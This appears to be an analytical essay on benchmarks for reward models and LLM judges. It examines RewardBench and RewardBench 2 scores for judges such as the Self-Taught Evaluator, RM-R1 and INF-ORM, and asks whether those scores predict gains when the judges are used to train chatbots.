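The judge built by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues is a good test of how well RewardBench can tell judges apart, because their claim rests mainly on that benchmark. They set out to train the judge without human preference labels. A language model answered each of 20,582 real user prompts that call for reasoning, then wrote a related but different prompt and a good answer to it. This second answer was used as the rejected answer to the original prompt.

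Next, a language model wrote 15 judgments of each pair. The researchers kept one that picked the intended winner and discarded the pair if none did. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these judgments, used the trained model to write better ones, and repeated the cycle until they had five versions of the model.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
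| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| Round 1 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| Round 2 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| Round 3 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 87.5 |
| Round 4 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 87.7 |
| Round 5 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| With 32 votes | 96.9 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 82.5 | 88.7 |

The paper reports a rise from 75.4 to 88.3, but the starting score includes Prior Sets at half weight and the later ones do not. On the four categories used for the later scores, the model started at 76.1, so the gain is 12.3 points instead of 12.9.

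RewardBench can easily detect that gain, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.0 even without pairing. It can also detect the 4.4-point gain between the first round and the fifth and, barely, the 2.1-point gain between the first and the second. After that, the changes between rounds are too small to detect. The rise from round 3 to round 5 is 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.9. Over those rounds, the Chat Hard score probably did keep improving, with 23 more correct pairs, but the Reasoning score fell by 2.9 points.

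The benefit of voting is also uncertain. It adds 0.4 points, nearly all in Reasoning, and this gain is smaller than the spread between random orders of the answers. The baseline is unclear too, because the paper's table lists the 32-vote result under round 5 while the text places it in round 3. If the text is right, voting added 1.2 points. Pair-level results would show whether voting corrected more verdicts than it made wrong.

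The gain is statistically significant, but some of it may not reflect better general judgment. The rejected answers in the training data are good answers to a similar prompt, which is also how LLMBar Neighbor and GPTInst are designed, and those two subsets make up 226 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs. When Wang, Kulikov and colleagues instead asked for a bad answer to the original prompt, the resulting judge scored 80.7, about 3 points lower than one round of the main method.

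The final judge improved less on tests of a different design. Its agreement with human judges rose from 77.8 to 78.9 percent on MT-Bench and from 65.5 to 71.0 percent on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data.

The 22-point rise in Safety is also odd because training on coding prompts alone raised the score from 69.2 to 85.3, and training on grade-school math raised it to 79.4, though neither teaches much about dangerous requests. The model could probably already distinguish dangerous answers from safe ones, and the training taught it to use that ability in its verdicts.

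### Does it match judges trained on human labels?

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues write that their judge matches the top reward models trained with labeled data. This was not true of the field in mid-2024, when Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had 92.0 and ArmoRM 90.4. Both leads over the judge's 88.3 are larger than chance would explain.

They also make a narrower claim, about models with the same base. It has more support, though the result depends on the comparison:

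| Judge built on Llama 3 70B | Average | Difference from 88.3 | Can RewardBench resolve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's reward model, HelpSteer2 labels | 88.8 | −0.5 | No |
| Generative judge, HelpSteer2 labels, one round | 85.6 | +2.7 | Yes |
| Generative judge, HelpSteer2 labels, best of four rounds | 87.0 | +1.3 | No |

The label-free judge wins clearly in the middle row, but it had five rounds of training and the judge with human labels had one. After one round each, the judge with human labels was ahead, 85.6 to 83.9. When both were trained repeatedly, the label-free judge led by 1.3 points, about 1.4 standard errors. Synthetic pairs therefore did about as well as some 10,000 human-annotated ones, which is fairly impressive, but there is no good evidence that they did better.

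"About as well" means only that no difference was found, which is weaker than showing that there is none. In the comparison with NVIDIA's reward model, the 95 percent range runs from 2.3 points behind to 1.3 points ahead. The Self-Taught Evaluator leads by 5.3 points in Chat but trails by 9.7 in Reasoning (81.0 to 90.7), where it makes about twice as many errors. The near tie would badly mislead anyone who needs a judge for math and code.

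The process was also not entirely free of human preferences, because it starts from a chat model that Meta had already trained to be helpful and safe. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues list this dependence among the method's limitations.

### Later reasoning judges

RM-R1, the judge that writes its own criteria or solution before comparing answers, scored 91.4 on RewardBench in its best version. Chen and colleagues built it in stages from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 85.8. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 89.5, instructions to write criteria to 90.1, sorting prompts into chat and reasoning to 90.8, and imitating stronger models' judgments to 91.4. They call sorting, imitation and reinforcement learning all indispensable. The RewardBench scores support the gain from reinforcement learning and, narrowly, the combined gain from the last three steps. Each of those three steps added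 only 0.6 or 0.7 points, which is too little to show that it helped on its own.

Any benefit from reasoning is just as hard to see on RewardBench. Chen and colleagues trained the same base model on the same data to give only the verdict, and it scored 90.9, half a point less than RM-R1. On RMB, another reward model benchmark, RM-R1 scored 73.0 and the verdict-only model scored 65.9.

Chen and colleagues' headline claim, that RM-R1 leads larger models by up to 4.9 percent, refers to an average of three benchmarks. On RewardBench, RM-R1 is 3.7 points behind INF-ORM, a difference too large to be chance. They also say that their 14-billion-parameter version consistently surpasses a newer Self-Taught Evaluator based on Llama 3.1 70B. It does on the other two benchmarks, but on RewardBench it scored 88.2 and the Self-Taught Evaluator scored 90.2.

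EvalPlanner (93.9) and J1-Llama-70B (93.3) come closer to the top. Without category scores, their standard errors can only be estimated, at roughly 0.5 points each. By that estimate, both are clearly better than the newer Self-Taught Evaluator, but the gap between them is too small to show which is better. EvalPlanner leads RM-R1 by 2.5 points using Chen and colleagues' figure for RM-R1, but by only 1.0 using the 92.9 in Skywork's list, so whether the lead is clear depends on which paper a reader trusts.

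Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, a generative judge, already scored 93.3 on RewardBench in autumn 2024. J1 has the same score, and EvalPlanner's is 0.6 points higher. Long reasoning may well have improved generative judges since then, but their RewardBench averages are no evidence that it did.

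## Harder tests and real use: what the same judges show elsewhere (October 2024 to late 2026)

RewardBench scores don't show whether the leading judges are really about equally good, or whether training with a higher-scoring judge produces a better chatbot. Harder benchmarks and training experiments provide evidence on both questions.

### What RewardBench 2 changed

Ai2 released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. The ICLR conference also lists the paper as *RewardEval*. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of which are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used benchmarks. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones. A judge gets credit only if it ranks the correct answer first, so guessing scores 25 percent, compared with 50 percent on the original RewardBench.

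| Domain | Prompts | The correct answer | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Has no factual errors | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program that checks the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right result | A majority vote of model answers, then a manual check of every prompt |
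| Safety | 450 | Refuses | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check of every prompt |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt as asked | The design, since the wrong answers respond to altered prompts |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | The benchmark's developers, with help from language models |

The Ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. Part of the score depends on ranking every correct answer above every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" loses credit, because a chatbot trained with it would learn to give the same answer every time.

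The final score is the plain mean of the six domains.

### How much of the fall comes from the format

Malik and colleagues report that leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B fell from 95.1 to 76.5. The Ties domain is scored differently, so the estimate below uses the other five, where INF-ORM averages 74.5, or 20.6 points below its RewardBench score.

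Some of this is arithmetic, as it was for RewardMATH. By the same reasoning, a judge that wins single comparisons with probability $p$ has a score against three wrong answers between

$$1-3(1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad p$$

The score reaches the upper limit if the model's errors all fall on the same prompts. For INF-ORM, $p = 0.951$ gives a range of 85.3 to 95.1. The four-way format can therefore explain at most 9.8 of the 20.6 points, which leaves at least 10.8 points for harder content.

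Under the bell-curve assumption used for RewardMATH, a judge that wins 95.1 percent of single comparisons would win about 88 percent of four-way ones. INF-ORM actually scored 74.5, which corresponds to winning about 88 percent of single comparisons. On this estimate, the four-way format accounts for about 7 points of the drop from 95.1, and the content accounts for about 14.

The content is not harder everywhere. Three of the new domains continue old categories, so INF-ORM's scores on them can be compared directly:

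| RewardBench category | Score | Range if only the format had changed | RewardBench 2 domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | 91.0 | 73.0 to 91.0 | Focus | 90.3 |
| Safety | 93.6 | 80.8 to 93.6 | Safety | 96.4 |
| Reasoning | 99.1 | 97.3 to 99.1 | Math | 69.9 |

INF-ORM scored higher in the new Safety domain than in the old one, even though it had to rank the correct answer above three wrong answers instead of one. This is probably because the correct answer in the new domain is always a refusal. RewardBench 2 has no counterpart to the 250 harmless prompts in the old category. As Malik and colleagues describe the domain, a judge that always ranked refusals first would get a perfect score.

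Focus also seems easier than Chat Hard, but Math is far harder than the old Reasoning category. The rest of the drop comes from Factuality and Precise Instruction Following, which have no counterpart in the original benchmark. INF-ORM scored 74.1 on the first and 41.9 on the second.

### The skills that the old average left out

The same pattern holds for other judges:

| Judge | Focus | Safety | Ties | Factuality | Math | Precise IF | Average |
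|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 90.3 | 96.4 | 86.2 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 91.7 | 96.9 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 67.2 | 37.5 | 75.3 |

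Of the 21 top judges that Malik and colleagues list, 17 score above 90 in Safety and 17 in Focus, but 14 score below 50 in Precise Instruction Following. A score of 41.9 is better than guessing, but it corresponds to picking the right answer in only about two of three single comparisons.

All four answers to a Precise Instruction Following prompt come from the same language model, so they are about equally good apart from whether they meet the constraint. A judge therefore can't pick the correct answer by recognizing which model writes better. RewardBench had nothing quite like this, although LLMBar also tests whether an answer follows the prompt.

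Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a prompted judge, leads the table in Math but does worst in Focus. The general chat models in this comparison date from 2025, so prompted judges in late 2026 can probably do better. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each chat model and kept the better result, which gives these models a slight advantage.

Part of the profile comes from the preference data used in training. Malik and colleagues trained reward models of their own, including two built on the same base, Ai2's chat model Tulu 3 8B SFT. The one trained on Ai2's Tulu preference data scored 71.3 in Focus and 74.3 in Factuality, while the one trained on the Skywork collection scored 93.7 in Focus and 62.9 in Factuality.

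Focus follows the design of LLMBar, and training on the Skywork data evidently builds a skill that carries over to new prompts of this kind. This suggests that Skywork's advantage in Chat Hard reflected a real but narrow ability. The same data also lowered the Factuality score, an effect that RewardBench largely didn't capture. Training on both collections gave 88.9 in Focus and 73.3 in Factuality.

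### Three close models on harder tests

Liu and colleagues list scores on several benchmarks for three models that stood within 1.2 points of one another on RewardBench:

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 93.9 | 76.7 | 65.8 |

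RewardBench 2 doesn't separate them. Their highest and lowest scores are 1.4 points apart, and the order has changed. The standard error for a model at this level is about 1.1 points, twice RewardBench's, because RewardBench 2 has fewer prompts and counts its small domains as much as its large ones. If the models' errors are independent, a lead would have to exceed about 3 points to be convincing.

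The domain scores of INF-ORM and the Skywork model are also close, differing by at most 4.4 points. One reason may be that INF-ORM uses Skywork data, an overlap that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) also points out. The 76.7 for NVIDIA's model deserves some caution because Liu and colleagues give no domain scores for the model and omit it from their detailed table. It is also missing from Malik and colleagues' list of top models, although that score was high enough to qualify.

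JudgeBench takes its pairs from difficult tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. INF-ORM scores 4.4 points higher than NVIDIA's model on it, but with only 350 pairs, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so this lead is also uncertain.

Harder tests separate other judges that scored similarly on RewardBench. ArmoRM and InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 90.4 and 90.2 on RewardBench but 66.5 and 56.3 on RewardBench 2. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 scored 95.0 on RewardBench, nearly matching INF-ORM, but fell 4 points behind it on RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues note that none of the Gemma variants with modified training losses beat the original Skywork v0.2 model on average across benchmarks, although some scored higher on RewardBench.

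The contrast is sharpest for EvalPlanner, the generative judge based on Llama 3.1 70B. It matches NVIDIA's model on RewardBench, at 93.9 in Liu and colleagues' list, but scores 50.9 on JudgeBench, 15 points below NVIDIA's model. Generative judges on JudgeBench see each pair in both orders and get no credit for contradictory verdicts. This scoring explains some of the gap, though inconsistency is still a weakness in a judge.

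Skywork's V2 model, which scored 96.4 on RewardBench, scored 80.0 on JudgeBench and 84.1 on RewardBench 2. Its lead over INF-ORM grows from 1.3 points on RewardBench to 7.6 on RewardBench 2 and 9.8 on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, it beats OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, 76.6 to 67.5, but o3-mini leads by 14 points in reasoning and 21 in coding. The experimental 40M version scored 83.4 overall on JudgeBench, though Zhilin Wang's test had already cast doubt on that result.

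### How closely the benchmarks agree

Researchers disagree about how well RewardBench predicts scores on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and called the correlations weak. They found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other benchmarks could improve, worsen or stay the same. Malik and colleagues reported correlations of 0.94 or more for 17 reward models they trained themselves.

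The next table shows Malik and colleagues' figures alongside correlations calculated from the scores of the eight earlier open reward models in Liu and colleagues' main comparison.

| Benchmark compared with RewardBench | 17 models trained by Ai2 | Eight earlier open models |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| RMB | – | 0.89 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| JudgeBench | – | 0.63 |
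| PPE, correctness | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| RM-Bench | 0.98 | 0.07 |

(PPE, or Preference Proxy Evaluations, tests agreement with people's votes in one part and recognition of correct answers in the other.)

Among the eight released models, those with higher RewardBench scores tend to agree more with human preferences, but RewardBench scores have almost no relation to scores on RM-Bench, which tests whether models favor correctness over style. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.71 could be due to chance, so the lower figures are rough.

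The wide range in model quality explains much of the difference between the columns. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained three of their 17 models on flipped labels, and every benchmark scores those three low. Without them, RewardBench's correlation with RM-Bench falls from 0.98 to 0.69, and its correlation with RewardBench 2 falls from 0.97 to 0.90. A benchmark can separate broken reward models from working ones and still do a poor job of ranking the working ones.

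Malik and colleagues also found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agree less for other developers' models than for their own. They suspect those developers had tuned their models to the older test.

### Training chatbots with nine reward models

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper that introduced PPE, Frick, Li and colleagues tested how benchmark scores relate to results in actual training. They used each of nine popular reward models, most with high RewardBench scores, to train the same chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

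The chat model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored them, and the answer it scored highest became the chosen answer. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank, the same for every reward model. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of the chat model on each reward model's pairs. In September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

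The table lists the Arena scores for six of the nine, ordered by RewardBench average. A 40-point lead means winning about 56 percent of votes.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena score of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 1172 |
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 1189 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
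| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 1200 |
| *No further training* | – | *1178* |

The three reward models with the highest RewardBench scores produced chatbots that did no better than the untrained original. The correlation in this table between RewardBench scores and results after training is −0.74. Frick and colleagues also report a negative correlation.

The margins of error are about ±10 points, so the four chatbots scoring between 1172 and 1176 are effectively tied. Six models are too few to show that higher RewardBench scores do harm, but the data count against the expectation that the top-scoring model, at 93.8, would train a better chatbot than one at 89.0.

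Athene-RM-70B (1216) and Athene-RM-8B (1209) had the best results. Some of the paper's researchers had helped build the Athene models, but the voters did not know which chatbot they were judging.

Chatbot Arena voters may also favor qualities that judges lose points for favoring on RewardBench. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports how often each reward model agreed with people's votes on hard prompts. Always picking the longer answer matched 59.8 percent of votes, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched only 56.6 percent. Yet Skywork ranked 20 chatbots almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Frick and colleagues found that such rank correlations had almost no relation to success in training, while accuracy on single comparisons predicted it best.

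Scores on their own benchmark correlated at 0.77 with the results after training. That is promising, but with nine reward models the true value could lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also examined dozens of combinations of measures and subjects, and some would correlate well by luck. They acknowledge that the results apply to one chat model and one training method, and that PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, may require different qualities in a reward model.

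### Picking the best answer, and training with PPO

Malik and colleagues tested reward models in both of their main uses. For best-of-N selection, Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks of math, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The quality of the selected answers correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87, and Factuality was the most predictive domain.

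This result depends on a fairly weak chatbot. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger ones, too many of the 16 answers were already correct for the picks to give a clear signal. A high RewardBench 2 score is therefore good evidence that a judge can select among answers of very uneven quality, but weaker evidence that it can help improve a strong chatbot.

Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table groups the reward models by their relation to the chatbot.

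| Reward models | Number | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 76.2–85.9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 87.1–88.3 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 88.6–89.3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, flipped labels | 3 | 21.9–67.9 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

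The reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on both benchmarks and picked the best answers, but using them in PPO training barely improved the chatbot. The most successful PPO run used a reward model that scored 76.2 on RewardBench, the lowest score among the models that weren't trained on flipped labels.

Across all 17 reward models, RewardBench scores have a correlation of 0.81 with the PPO results. Without the three spoiled models, the correlation is −0.81. For RewardBench 2, the figures are 0.72 and −0.72. Both benchmarks correctly give the spoiled models low scores, but among the working models, higher scores tended to go with worse training results.

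Malik and colleagues attribute this mostly to lineage. They recommend building the reward model from the same line of models as the chatbot it will train, and training it on similar prompts. Among the nine reward models that met both conditions, RewardBench 2 scores varied by nearly 19 points, but the chatbots trained with them using PPO performed almost equally well. They therefore argue that developers should copy the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model.

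Lineage has a narrow meaning here, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in later training. The pattern held when Malik and colleagues changed how far PPO could move the chatbot from its starting point, but the evidence for it comes from three mismatched reward models.

Frick and colleagues' results suggest that sharing a lineage with a chatbot is not enough for a reward model to improve it and, for DPO, may not be necessary. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has the same base as the chatbot they trained but did not improve it. InternLM2-7B-Reward comes from an unrelated family and raised the chatbot's Arena score from 1178 to 1204.

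Generative judges show a similar gap between tests and training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges did better on fixed test pairs but usually did worse when used as the reward in training. Larger judges did help, even when they were larger than the chatbot being trained. Another reward model, rather than people, measured the quality of the trained chatbots, so the reversal depends partly on how that model scores responses.

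### Is RewardBench 2 nearing its own ceiling?

The highest RewardBench 2 score with a full set of domain results appears to be 86.5, from Skywork's experimental 40M model in July 2025. The record in late 2026 may be higher. Wizwand lists a score of 92.1 without identifying the model or setup, so it is unclear whether the two scores are comparable.

Newer papers don't always use the whole test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and uses 100 prompts from each of the other domains to develop its method. Without Ties, Skywork V2's lead over LMUnit in the table above would grow from 2.0 points to 4.2. Setting aside 100 prompts leaves only 60 for testing Precise Instruction Following, so a score in that domain has a standard error of about 6 points.

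Focus and Safety are close to saturation. The 40M model scored 99.2 in Focus and 97.3 in Safety, or about 4 errors in 495 prompts and 12 in 450. Together they account for only 0.6 of the 13.5 points it lost. Precise Instruction Following accounts for 5.4, Math for 2.8, Ties for 2.7 and Factuality for 2.0.

Most of that remaining error probably reflects real weaknesses in the judges, because a program checked the constraints in Precise Instruction Following and people checked every math prompt. Judges with tools could improve quickly here, since a few lines of code can find a forbidden letter. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge, which chooses among checklists, reference answers and code checkers for each prompt.

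The highest achievable score on Factuality is less certain, because two language models supplied the labels and Malik and colleagues checked only a sample by hand. If both models made the same mistake, a judge that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

Stanford's AIMS database marks the original RewardBench as saturated, but not RewardBench 2. If a standard run confirmed a score of 92.1, a judge would be only 7.9 points short of a perfect score across the six domains, and the quality of the Factuality labels would start to affect the ranking.
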